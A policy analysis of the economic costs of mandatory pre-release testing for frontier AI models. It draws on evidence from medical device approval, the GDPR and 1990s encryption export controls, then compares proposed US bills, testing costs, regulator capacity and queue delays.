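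The benefit that Grennan and Town measured mostly doesn't carry over to AI testing. Doctors learned from the trials in that study which stents to choose, so they used more stents and chose better ones. Tests for dangerous capabilities do little to help most buyers choose a product. They mainly benefit people who might otherwise be attacked, most of whom are not the developer's customers. That benefit would not show up in sales figures, and developers would have less commercial reason to pay for the tests voluntarily. A study of AI testing would have to estimate the harm avoided, which is much harder than observing what hospitals buy.

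Learning after release could also be much better for AI than it was for stents. A company that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it and change its safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. In the stent model, if learning after sale were as good as a clinical trial and cost nothing, no extra trials before sale would be needed, and total benefits would rise by up to 18 percent. This supports shorter tests for hosted models, at least for risks that develop slowly enough for the company to respond, but not for open-weight models, which the developer can't monitor or recall.

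Rogers's results are weak evidence against testing frontier models, because he found gains from relaxing rules for established products and signs of greater risk with younger ones. They are better evidence for ending the tests once a level of capability has become familiar. The FDA is slow to relax rules for familiar products. It took nearly ten years to reclassify soft contact lenses, and a similar delay in AI would leave developers testing models far behind the frontier. The annual review of thresholds that Anthropic proposes would help avoid that delay.

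Stern's finding probably carries over best to AI, because any regulator can be unclear about what it requires. The first developers to go through a new AI review will have to find out what evidence satisfies officials, and later ones can copy them if the requirements become public. The first will mostly be large companies that can afford the extra cost of going first. But the federal framework of August 2026 is still secret, so a smaller developer may have to work out the requirements again.

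AI regulators could also adapt the 510(k) route by offering faster review to models that closely resemble ones they have already tested, which would suit small updates. But similarity is harder to establish for a model than for a pump, since a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards or give it a new skill. Even for devices, the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, criticised the 510(k) route in 2011 as insufficient to assure safety. A quick set of tests for dangerous capabilities would be better evidence than comparing technical descriptions.

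Fees like the FDA's would cost frontier developers little and could reduce queues. If 15 models a year needed testing and developers paid the full premarket approval fee for each, the agency would collect about $9.6 million. That would pay for 38 employees at $250,000 each, slightly more than the EU AI Office had in its evaluation unit in July 2026. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 0.13 percent of it on one fee.

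## The GDPR and what it cost small firms

The GDPR, the European Union's main privacy law, put similar duties on firms of very different sizes, though it does not make them wait for approval as device makers must. Economists have studied its effects on the small firms. The GDPR also affected many companies through their suppliers, and a law on testing frontier models would affect startups mostly in the same way.

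The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. The law covers almost any information about an identifiable person. A firm needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, to use that information. It must let people see, correct, delete or move their data, keep the data secure, and report breaches within 72 hours. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

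The GDPR became enforceable on a single date and bound some firms but not others, so economists could compare changes among European firms with changes elsewhere, much as Rogers did with types of medical device. Johnson (2023) explains in *Economic research on privacy regulation* that this comparison is imperfect because the law also binds foreign firms that target EU residents, and some global companies adopted the same practices everywhere. If American firms in a comparison group also bore some of the cost, the comparison will understate the GDPR's cost.

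### Investment in European startups

In *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared technology venture deals in the EU, the United States and the rest of the world from 2014 to 2019. After GDPR enforcement began, the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States, and by a similar amount relative to the rest of the world. First funding rounds fell by 17.8 percent. The drop was 22.7 percent for startups selling to consumers and 12.4 percent for those selling to businesses.

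Deals by foreign investors fell by 22 percent relative to the American trend, compared with 12 percent for investors from the startup's own country. This fits the idea that uncertainty caused much of the harm, since local investors probably had a better sense of how strictly their regulator would enforce the law.

Some investment may have moved from Europe to America rather than disappeared, which would exaggerate the result. Suppose each region would have had 100 deals, and investors moved ten from Europe to America. Europe would have 90 deals and America 110, so Europe would be 18 percent behind America even though it lost only 10 percent of its deals.

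Investors also changed how they invested in Europe. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that EU deals led by Americans fell by about 21 percent, while joint deals between European and American investors became about 37 percent more likely. Americans mostly joined these deals as junior partners. European investors did not make up the difference by leading more deals.

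A later version of that study, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), also compares industries that depend heavily on data with those that don't. The comparison helps rule out explanations such as a weak European economy, which would have hurt both. In the data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European investors fell by 19.2 percent. This is good evidence that the GDPR changed who invested, but it doesn't measure the total loss of funding.

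Investors could also have postponed deals until they saw how regulators behaved. That would explain why the fall was largest in the first six months, but part of it lasted into 2019. The data end that year, so they can't show whether European startups eventually caught up.

### The missing apps

The most dramatic estimates concern mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps used to disappear each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared around the time enforcement began. Over the surrounding year, about 1.1 million more apps disappeared than usual. The rate of new app releases fell by 47 percent.

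The researchers lacked a good comparison group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did 38 to 50 percent of apps from six other countries, including India and Japan. Either the law affected developers all over the world, as they believe, or something else was removing apps.

Two University of Oxford researchers argued in 2022 that Google itself was removing many of the apps. The company had started clearing out old and low-quality apps, and by the researchers' figures its store lost about 600,000 between late March and the end of April 2018, before enforcement of the GDPR began. The total number of apps in Apple's store did not fall similarly. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's action against apps that violated privacy rules and concluded that its timing did not match the exits, but they did not account for the removal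 of outdated apps. Their estimate that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps is therefore probably too high.

The fall in new apps is stronger evidence, because new apps also halved in Apple's store, where Google's cleanup can't have caused the drop. The researchers also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

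Losing many of these apps may have done little harm. Apps that asked for access to sensitive information were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as those that did not. Developers also know how popular their existing apps are, so they would tend to withdraw the least used first.

This objection is weaker for apps that never launched, because nobody can reliably predict which new app will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. The researchers estimated that fewer launches would eventually reduce the value consumers get from apps by about a third. They attributed the entire fall in launches to the GDPR and didn't count any benefit from better privacy.

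### Why large suppliers gained share

Websites rely on outside companies for services such as advertising and counting visitors. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, tracked which suppliers more than 27,000 large websites used before and after GDPR enforcement began. Within a week, the sites' use of suppliers fell by 15 percent for EU visitors, while concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 percent. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook increased their relative share.

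A supplier can gain market share this way even while losing customers. Suppose one large supplier serves 80 websites and ten small suppliers serve ten websites each. The large supplier has 80 of the 180 contracts, or 44 percent. If websites then cancel four contracts with the large supplier and 23 with the small ones, the total falls by 15 percent, but the large supplier's share rises to 50 percent. Concentration, measured as the sum of squared market shares, rises by 19 percent.

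One possible reason small suppliers lost more is that fixed compliance costs take a larger share of their revenue. But websites dropped these suppliers within days, and higher costs take longer than that to drive a company out of a market.

Customers' caution explains the speed better. A website that shared visitors' data with a careless supplier could face penalties itself, and checking an unfamiliar company takes effort. Dropping the small supplier was an easy way to reduce the risk, even if that supplier obeyed the law. In a 2020 draft, Johnson and colleagues reported that websites facing greater penalties dropped more suppliers, which also suggests caution.

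When websites cut back on suppliers, they may have kept the large ones because their products were better. Johnson and Shriver list this possibility in *Data minimization & concentration*, along with better compliance. They also considered whether visitors consented more readily to famous companies, but found no evidence that consent requests had increased concentration. Johnson's survey says this is because websites rarely display their list of suppliers prominently.

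These explanations call for different remedies. An exemption for small suppliers would remove their compliance costs but not reassure their customers. It could make customers more nervous, because an exempt supplier would have no official assessment to show. A cheap and widely recognised certificate would do more to reassure customers, although small suppliers would still have to pay for it.

### The cost of using data

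The best evidence on established firms comes from the records of a large cloud computing provider. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares the provider's European and American customers in the same industries and with similar earlier usage, from July 2015 to March 2020. The sample of about 37,000 firms excludes multinationals, because the GDPR might apply to only part of their data. By the second year of enforcement, European firms stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computing than comparable American firms.

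The researchers used changes in firms' mix of storage and computing to estimate that the GDPR had the same effect as a 22.4 percent increase in the cost of data. The increase was about 29 percent for the smallest fifth of firms and 14 percent for the largest fifth. The table shows how these increases affected total costs.

| | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
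| Increase in the combined cost of data and computing | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Spending on data and computing, as a share of revenue | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Increase in total production costs | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

Total costs rose very little because firms spend much more on computing than on storing data, and more on staff and other inputs than on either. The increase still came to about €18 billion a year across all three industries.

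These figures cover only costs that grow with the amount of data a firm uses. They leave out fixed costs, such as a data protection officer or a new compliance system, which matter most to small firms. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys that put the cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. Large firms paid about 40 times as much, but many must have had hundreds or thousands of times the revenue.

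The survey averages vary a lot with the firms surveyed, so the small-business figure may be far from typical. Another survey, cited by Johnson, found that 74 percent of small and mid-sized organisations had spent more than $100,000. For a software company with $2 million in revenue, spending $100,000 in one year would take 5 percent of revenue, about eight times the 0.62 percent in the table. The cloud study is therefore reassuring about most established firms, but not about very small ones. It also includes only firms that used the cloud before the GDPR took effect, so it excludes startups that never launched.

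### Which effects lasted

Some of the GDPR's effects faded within months, while others grew.

| Effect | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer EU venture deals | Largest in the first six months | Partly remained in 2019 |
| Fewer new apps | Down by about half in late 2018 | Unknown after October 2019 |
| Fewer website suppliers | Down 15 percent in a week | Back to the earlier level within months |
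| Higher concentration among suppliers | Up 17 percent in a week | Gone by the end of 2018, except in advertising |
| Less stored data | Smaller reduction in the first year | Down 26 percent in the second year |

Weak enforcement may explain why websites went back to using as many suppliers as before. Johnson notes that regulators did not fine this industry until the end of 2020, although the industry was also growing for other reasons, which may have contributed. When the French regulator set websites a new deadline in April 2021, they again cut suppliers and the market again became more concentrated. The increase in concentration therefore seems to depend on whether companies expect regulators to act.

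An AI testing law would probably be much easier to enforce than the GDPR. A regulator responsible for a handful of developers can easily check whether each one has submitted its latest model, so lax enforcement would not reduce the costs over time. They might still fall as developers and evaluators gained experience.

The evidence on innovation is more mixed. Johnson describes a survey of German firms in which 35 percent said that data protection rules hampered their innovation and about 5 percent said the opposite. The same research found a shift from radical to incremental innovation, whereas the French employment rules discussed earlier mainly reduced incremental improvements. Another study found that patents rose 30 percent among IT service companies, but the estimate was imprecise.

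### What privacy is worth

Most of these studies measure the GDPR's costs but not its benefits. Johnson acknowledges that economists have perhaps neglected the law's intended benefits, partly because privacy is hard to value. In the cloud study, for example, a fall in stored data counts as a burden on firms, even though reducing unnecessary data was one of the law's aims.

In a survey taken before enforcement began, Polish university students said they would pay €6.50 a month each for four of the rights in the law. If all 450 million people in the EU valued those rights equally, the benefit would be about €35 billion a year, nearly twice the €18 billion in added production costs. This comparison is very rough because students may not resemble other Europeans, people often say they would pay more than they really would, and the cost figure leaves out fixed costs and lost startups. It does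 show that a law can reduce investment and still be worth having.

### Firms that build on other companies' models

The GDPR applied to more than 20 million firms and had no minimum firm size, according to slides by Jiménez Hernández, one of the researchers behind the cloud study. A testing rule with the compute and revenue thresholds discussed earlier would cover only a few developers. The falls in venture deals and new apps are therefore weak evidence against such a rule, because most startups would have no new legal duties to worry investors, though they are better evidence against a rule that covers firms of every size.

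Startups that the rule doesn't cover could still pay for it through higher prices. Suppose testing costs a developer $10 million a year, as in the earlier EU example, and the developer passes all of this on to its customers. Its prices would rise by 0.2 percent if it has $5 billion in revenue, or by 2 percent if it has $500 million. A startup that spends 30 percent of its budget on access to the model would then see its total costs rise by 0.06 percent or 0.6 percent. Even the higher figure is about the same as the increase Demirer and colleagues found for software firms.

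Competition would probably stop the smaller developer from passing on the full amount, since its larger rivals would have less to recover. But if testing drove that developer out of the market, the remaining developers might raise prices by much more than the cost of the tests. A 10 percent price increase would add 3 percent to the same startup's costs. The effect on competition between model developers could therefore matter more to startups than the cost of testing.

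The GDPR made websites cautious about small suppliers because the websites had their own legal duties. A law that puts the duty to test only on developers gives their customers less reason to worry. Some large buyers might still insist on a tested model, a risk that open-weight developers already face under the federal framework. Letting exempt developers volunteer for the tests would help if the fee were low and the wait short.

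Delays could cost startups more than higher prices would. Suppose a startup earns and spends $200,000 a month, and a new model would let it sell 20 percent more. A 30-day hold would cost it $40,000 in sales. If half of that would have been profit, the startup would lose $20,000, compared with $14,400 a year from a 2 percent increase in model prices. The loss would be smaller if its competitors had to wait too, because some customers would buy a month later, and larger if a competitor had early access. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured either cost for AI.

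Startups are also affected by how their suppliers comply. Jia and colleagues note that many large platforms announced their approach to the GDPR only around the day enforcement began, and that some changed it later. Smaller firms that relied on those platforms could not know in advance what compliance would require. An AI developer could similarly satisfy evaluators by limiting who can use a model or by blocking more requests, as Anthropic did when its new filter for Fable 5 also caught harmless coding requests. A security startup could then lose a feature its product needs, even if the testing law did not apply to it. Early notice of such changes and continued access to the older model would give the startup time to adapt.

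## US encryption export controls and the move of development abroad

American export controls on encryption in the 1990s depended on where a product came from, whereas the GDPR also binds foreign firms. A company that wrote the same software abroad, without American help, could sell it almost anywhere. If strict national rules drive development offshore, these controls should have done so.

### How the controls worked

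Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. Until late 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), companies could export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits fairly freely after a single review. Stronger products usually needed a State Department licence, although officials made exceptions for banks and American companies' foreign offices. People in the United States could use encryption of any strength.

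A 40-bit key gave little protection. In January 1996 a student at MIT broke a 40-bit message in eight days on one $83,000 computer, which could have tried every key in 15 days. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities, so the same machine would have needed about 2,700 years to try them all. Foreign buyers who cared about security therefore had a good reason to avoid American encryption exports.

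Licensing decisions had no deadline, companies could not challenge them in court, and officials sometimes classified the reasons for a refusal. The National Security Agency said it usually decided within a few weeks of a formal application. Companies replied that most of the delay came earlier, while they negotiated over what the agency would accept. One company asked to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts promised a quick approval, but the company was still waiting more than a year later. Small companies without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products altogether.

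The government relaxed the rules in stages:

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | The Commerce Department took over commercial encryption. Companies could export 56-bit products if they planned to add "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain keys. |
| January 2000 | Companies could export products of any strength to most non-government customers, 30 days after submitting them for technical review. |
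| October 2000 | Companies could export most products to the EU and eight other countries as soon as they notified the government. |

The January 2000 rule looks much like a 30-day release hold with a firm deadline. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), officials denied nine of the 1,094 encryption licence applications they processed in fiscal year 2000. But a low refusal rate is a poor measure of the burden. The National Research Council's committee heard from companies that never applied because officials had told them informally to expect a refusal. A law on AI testing could similarly lead developers to drop some models even if it blocked almost none.

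### Whether foreign companies filled the gap

In 1996 the committee found that foreign companies had not yet replaced the missing American products. Specialist encryption programs were available in many countries, but most customers wanted encryption built into ordinary software, and American companies dominated that market. Some of the foreign programs were also poor, including a British product that let users choose a single-character key.

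The committee still worried about future foreign competition. It pointed out that software takes little capital to develop, so competitors could appear more easily than in manufacturing, even if only one country had weak controls.

Signs of foreign growth were clearer three years later. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) identified 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. They judged the foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average. Part of the work was paid for by Americans for Computer Privacy, which the trade association CCIA (1998), one of its founding members, described as a coalition of business interests opposed to new federal restrictions on encryption.

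The survey counted products rather than sales, so a program with ten users counted as much as one with a million. It also could not separate the effect of the controls from that of the internet's growth, which was increasing demand for encryption everywhere.

A later survey suggests that the controls only partly explain why encryption products were developed abroad. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products, of which 546, or 63 percent, came from outside the United States, compared with 41 percent in December 1997. The two surveys may not be fully comparable, but foreign developers evidently did not need strict American controls to compete.

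The German company Brokat is better evidence of harm. Hoffman and colleagues quote a 1998 report in which a presidential advisory committee said that Brokat entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so American companies lost sales of much more than encryption.

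### Forecasts of lost sales

Industry groups made some very large estimates of the controls' cost. These groups included the Software Publishers Association and the Business Software Alliance, which represented software companies, and the Computer Systems Policy Project, which represented 13 large technology companies. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, published a later estimate.

| Publisher | Estimate | What it counted |
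|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association | $160 million in 1993 | Known losses, from a survey by another association |
| Business Software Alliance | $6 billion to $9 billion | Revenue "at risk" in 1993 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $30 billion to $60 billion in 2000 | Possible lost sales of computer systems |
| Economic Strategy Institute | $35 billion to $96 billion over five years | Direct and indirect losses |

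The first three publishers represented companies that wanted the controls relaxed. It is unclear who paid for the Economic Strategy Institute's study. Gillogly (1998), in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*, reports that the study's main author called it the first systematic calculation by an organisation outside the high-tech industry. The total included losses to businesses that avoided cheaper computer networks because they did not trust the security. McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, relayed a colleague's question about whether the higher figure was just somebody's best guess.

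Nobody can check the largest forecasts against what happened, because the government had removed most of the restrictions by 2000. The only figure for known losses is by far the smallest, but it may be too low because companies often don't find out why they lost a customer. The National Research Council's committee estimated the affected market at anywhere from a few hundred million dollars a year to more than 100 times that amount.

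Even an accurate count of lost exports would overstate the cost to the country. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explains that the economic loss is usually only a fraction of the lost sales. A programmer who isn't writing encryption software for export, for example, can write something else.

### RSA in Australia and Sun in Russia

RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, is the clearest case of development moving abroad. In January 1999 it announced an Australian subsidiary with a development centre in Brisbane. According to American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley*, the subsidiary's toolkit was the first RSA product available outside the United States that supported keys of any length. The Commerce Department approved the plan provided that RSA made the product without American technology or personnel, as Bellovin (1999)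 noted in *RSA's Australian deal*.

RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, said moving production offshore was the only way to compete abroad with rivals such as Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company. Tech Monitor reports that he also chose Australia for its expertise. RSA hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two Australians who had written SSLeay, the free program behind the new toolkit.

The controls therefore led RSA, an American company, to develop a product abroad, but it kept its American business and owned the new one. Hoffman and colleagues found that Sun Microsystems and PGP, another encryption company, had also bought foreign expertise and left it abroad. They concluded that technology was not "slipping away from the United States", because other countries already had the skills.

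Sun's attempt went less smoothly. In May 1997 it announced that it would sell encryption software from Elvis+, a Moscow company in which it held a 10 percent stake. Sun planned to supply foreign customers through distributors outside the United States so that it would not export the product itself. The law firm Steptoe warned in *Sun's Delivery Of Russian Crypto Is Delayed* that officials might still treat Sun's earlier publication of the underlying protocol as a controlled export.

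Nine months after the Commerce Department opened a review, Sun still had not started selling the software. A Wall Street Journal article reproduced in *Sun to hold Elvis+ export* (EKR, 1998) reports that Sun's lawyers had told the company it did not need permission. Sun waited anyway, partly because it was a major supplier to the government. The executive who led the project left to start a company in Europe with the founder of Elvis+, taking on much of the Russian team. This moved one American manager abroad, but the programmers had never worked in the United States.

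American companies do not seem to have lost their lead for long. RSA had sales of $282.7 million in 2001, and *RSA Security Inc* describes its encryption software as the industry's de facto standard for more than a decade. Baltimore Technologies was worth £5.5 billion at its peak but later sold its core business for £5 million, according to Tech Monitor. The end of the controls probably did not cause that collapse, since *Public-Key Security Takes Another Hit* (Fisher, 2001) describes RSA and the Canadian company Entrust as struggling too. In 2016 the United States still had far more encryption products than any other single country (Fortune, 2016).

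Despite this recovery, the controls did lasting harm to some companies, which never won back the customers they lost. The government relaxed the rules before foreign suppliers had much time to establish themselves, and another ten years of controls might have done much more damage.

### Whether AI developers have moved

No AI developer is widely known to have relocated since 2024 to avoid a safety test, though several have threatened to leave or have moved for other reasons.

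In August 2024 OpenAI warned Senator Wiener that SB 1047, California's proposed testing law, could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that this made no sense, because the bill was not limited to companies based in California. The governor vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. After California passed a milder disclosure law a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco.

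The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California during a dispute over the company's plan to change its corporate structure. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave.

Other companies have moved or built elsewhere for reasons other than AI regulation. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, citing a California law about schools and students' gender identity. A month later he supported SB 1047. His AI company, xAI, put its first large data centre in Memphis, where an empty factory and available electricity helped it build quickly. Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025. Press reports linked that move to American limits on investment and technology rather than to China's pre-launch tests.

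The lack of a clear case of relocation is only weak evidence that testing rules don't drive developers away. American developers have not yet faced a compulsory testing law, and the EU's duties apply wherever a developer is based, so moving would not avoid them. A founder who chose another country from the start would also leave no record of a move.

### When moving helps

A developer gains from moving only if the rule depends on where it works.

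| Rule | What brings a developer under it | Could moving avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| US encryption controls | Exporting products made with American technology or staff | Yes, with a separate foreign team |
| EU AI Act | Putting a model on the EU market | Only by giving up European customers |
| China's pre-launch assessment | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Only by giving up those users |
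| China's draft AI export controls | Sending listed technology out of China | Perhaps, by developing it elsewhere from the start |

The directive that restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 was also an export control, so it resembled the encryption rules more than the EU's testing duties.

A US testing law would be better for both safety and competition if it covered every model offered to American customers, not only those trained in the United States. It would then work like the EU's law, and a developer could not escape it by moving to Toronto. If it covered only models trained in the United States, a developer could leave and keep its American customers, and foreign rivals could sell them untested models.

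A law tied to sales has two important gaps, however. It doesn't cover a model that the developer uses internally and never sells. To restrict internal use, a government would have to regulate companies based on where they develop models, which would give them more reason to leave. Open-weight models are also hard to control this way, because a foreign developer with no American business could publish its weights online, and American regulators would have little power over it.

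Even when a rule depends on location, moving frontier AI development is much harder than moving encryption software. Young and Hudson could write SSLeay on ordinary computers. The training run in the earlier example needed 100,000 specialised chips and 140 megawatts of power, about as much as 100,000 American homes use. If moving the chips left them idle for 30 days, the developer would lose $144 million of computing time at the earlier rental price, more than 14 times the hypothetical $10 million annual compliance budget. The developer might also need American licences to export the chips.

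A developer that moves abroad may not have to move its chips, because researchers in London can train a model in a Texas data centre. A law based only on the location of a company's headquarters would therefore be easy to avoid. A law based on the location of the chips would be harder to avoid, at least until the developer needed a new data centre. If the law also barred a company that moved abroad from using its American researchers or their existing technology, a condition RSA accepted in Australia, most frontier developers that left would have to start again.

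## The bills before Congress

Three bills in Congress would replace the current federal review, which is secret and formally voluntary, with rules set by law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The oldest bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced the SAFE AI Act on November 19, and a discussion draft followed. Senator Adam Schiff introduced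 the MONITOR Act on December 3. This Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

### Who would test models and who could stop them

The table adds OpenAI's June proposal, under which the government would test models but could not block them.

| | FRONTIER | SAFE AI | MONITOR | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private verifiers | CAISI |
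| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Model meets government standards | Government approval | CAISI has finished, or has missed its deadline |
| Government's power to stop a release | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

MONITOR is the closest to drug or device approval, because every covered model would have to wait for a licence. FRONTIER probably involves the least waiting. Its July text has verifiers review a company's safety framework, governance and handling of risks, which is more like auditing the company than testing one model. As a backstop, the same text lets an official suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients.

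SAFE could slow development the most, because evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. If that also held up work on the next model, the delays would add up with every generation, as in the earlier example of a 30-day hold. SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would slow development far more than any test, but it might also prevent far more harm.

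### Which developers the bills cover

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations. It then sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, and a company must exceed a tier's minimums for both to reach it.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
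|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus assessment by a licensed verifier |

Very few startups will spend $1 billion on AI in three years, so the spending test is their main protection. The revenue test creates an odd gap, because a laboratory that had raised $5 billion and spent it all on training, but had not yet sold anything, would belong to neither tier.

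The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which protects small developers from being newly covered by a rule change. But capable models are already falling below the compute threshold as algorithms improve. If the revised bill keeps this provision, only Congress could bring such models back under the rules.

The July text has no general exemption for open-weight models, unlike the current federal framework. It lists publishing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change big enough to require an assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had sold access to a hosted model for six months would therefore have to assess it again before posting the weights. This seems reasonable, since people who download a model can remove its safeguards, but it puts the extra work on the developers who earn least from a release.

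None of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws. The June draft that preceded FRONTIER would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would still have taken precedence over new state rules on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure. Stan describes a separate Senate draft from September that would override state AI laws and give developers a legal duty of care. Without preemption, developers could face federal tests on top of state ones. The added cost is small while the state laws resemble one another, but could become large if a big state required its own approval.

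### When the duties would begin

FRONTIER's July text gives regulators 180 days to write the main rules, and developers' duties start a year after the bill becomes law. Most of SAFE would take effect after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay SAFE's biggest problem. A developer that finishes a model every 60 days would release about nine during the delay.

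Regulators may still struggle to be ready. In its review of OpenAI's proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, officials had not settled the definition of an incident that companies must report. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill creates the responsible official in one line of its definitions. That official would have to set minimum standards for safety frameworks, license the verifiers, handle their reports and decide which changes to a model count as substantial.

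Most of the verifiers don't exist yet. The July text would make each applicant describe its methods, show that its staff are qualified and prove its independence from the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a good reason to be careful, but also a reason to recommend fixes in every report, whether or not the model needs them, and developers would pay for the unnecessary ones.

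### What it costs to test a model

Running a model through standard tests is cheap. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had spent $2,767 testing OpenAI's o1 on seven benchmarks. Later that year the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project, ran nine models through nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or roughly $500 for each combination of model and benchmark.

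Tests for dangerous capabilities cost much more, because they need experts in hacking or biology to design the tasks, look for ways around the safeguards and interpret the results. None of the bills' sponsors seems to have published an estimate of the cost per model, but two rough calculations give a range.

The low estimate adds the cost of staff to the cost of computing. Suppose the government employs two teams of 20 specialists at $250,000 a person, or $10 million a year. If they test 24 models a year, staff cost about $420,000 per model. Suppose each test uses ten billion output tokens. At $50 per million, the price of Fable 5, that adds $500,000, for a total of about $0.9 million per model.

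The Institute for Security and Technology reads the June House draft as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI. Dividing that among 24 models gives the high estimate of $4.2 million each. This overstates the cost of testing, since the budget would also pay for CAISI to write standards and work with other governments.

| Compared with | At $0.9 million per test | At $4.2 million per test |
|---|---|---|
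| A $144 million training run | 0.6 percent | 3 percent |
| A $14 million training run | 6 percent | 30 percent |
| $500 million in annual revenue, one model a year | 0.2 percent | 0.8 percent |
| $68 billion in annual revenue, six models a year | 0.01 percent | 0.04 percent |

These figures leave out the time the developer's own staff spend answering questions and preparing special versions of the model. Even if staff time doubled the cost, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend less than 2 percent of that revenue on testing. The direct cost of testing is therefore a weak argument against a bill that covers only large developers, though it is a strong one against applying the same tests to a startup with a $14 million training run and little or no revenue.

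The bills also differ in who would pay for testing. Under FRONTIER, a developer would probably hire and pay its own verifier, which raises the usual concern about auditors who depend on their clients for income. Taxpayers would presumably pay for most of SAFE's government testing, unless Congress charged developers fees like the FDA's.

### CAISI's capacity

CAISI had done about 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since its first testing agreements with developers in August 2024. Some took much less work than a full pre-release test would.

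CAISI has done this with very little money. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls its funding precarious and puts its budget at roughly a tenth of that of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. The UK institute has had about £66 million a year, so a tenth would be around $9 million. There seems to be no recent official headcount for CAISI, but $9 million would pay for at most 36 people at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing. The estimate may predate CAISI's expansion in 2026, but even so, $100 million a year would be a very large increase.

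Money alone might not be enough, because the Institute for Security and Technology expects the main constraint to be a shortage of experts, whom AI companies also want to hire, rather than a shortage of computing power. OpenAI suggests giving CAISI the special hiring powers that Congress created for its semiconductor programme. These would let CAISI hire faster but would not close the pay gap with AI companies.

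### Why a busy testing team creates long waits

A testing agency can have enough staff to do all its work and still keep developers waiting for months. The following illustration does not use data from CAISI.

Suppose one team receives two models every 30 days on average and needs an average of 12 days for each. The models arrive at random times, and the tests vary widely in length. The team is busy 24 days out of 30, or 80 percent of the time, so it seems to have capacity to spare. For a queue of this kind,

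average time to a result = average test time / (1 − share of time busy),

which gives 12 / 0.2, or 60 days. Developers spend 48 of those days waiting for the team to start.

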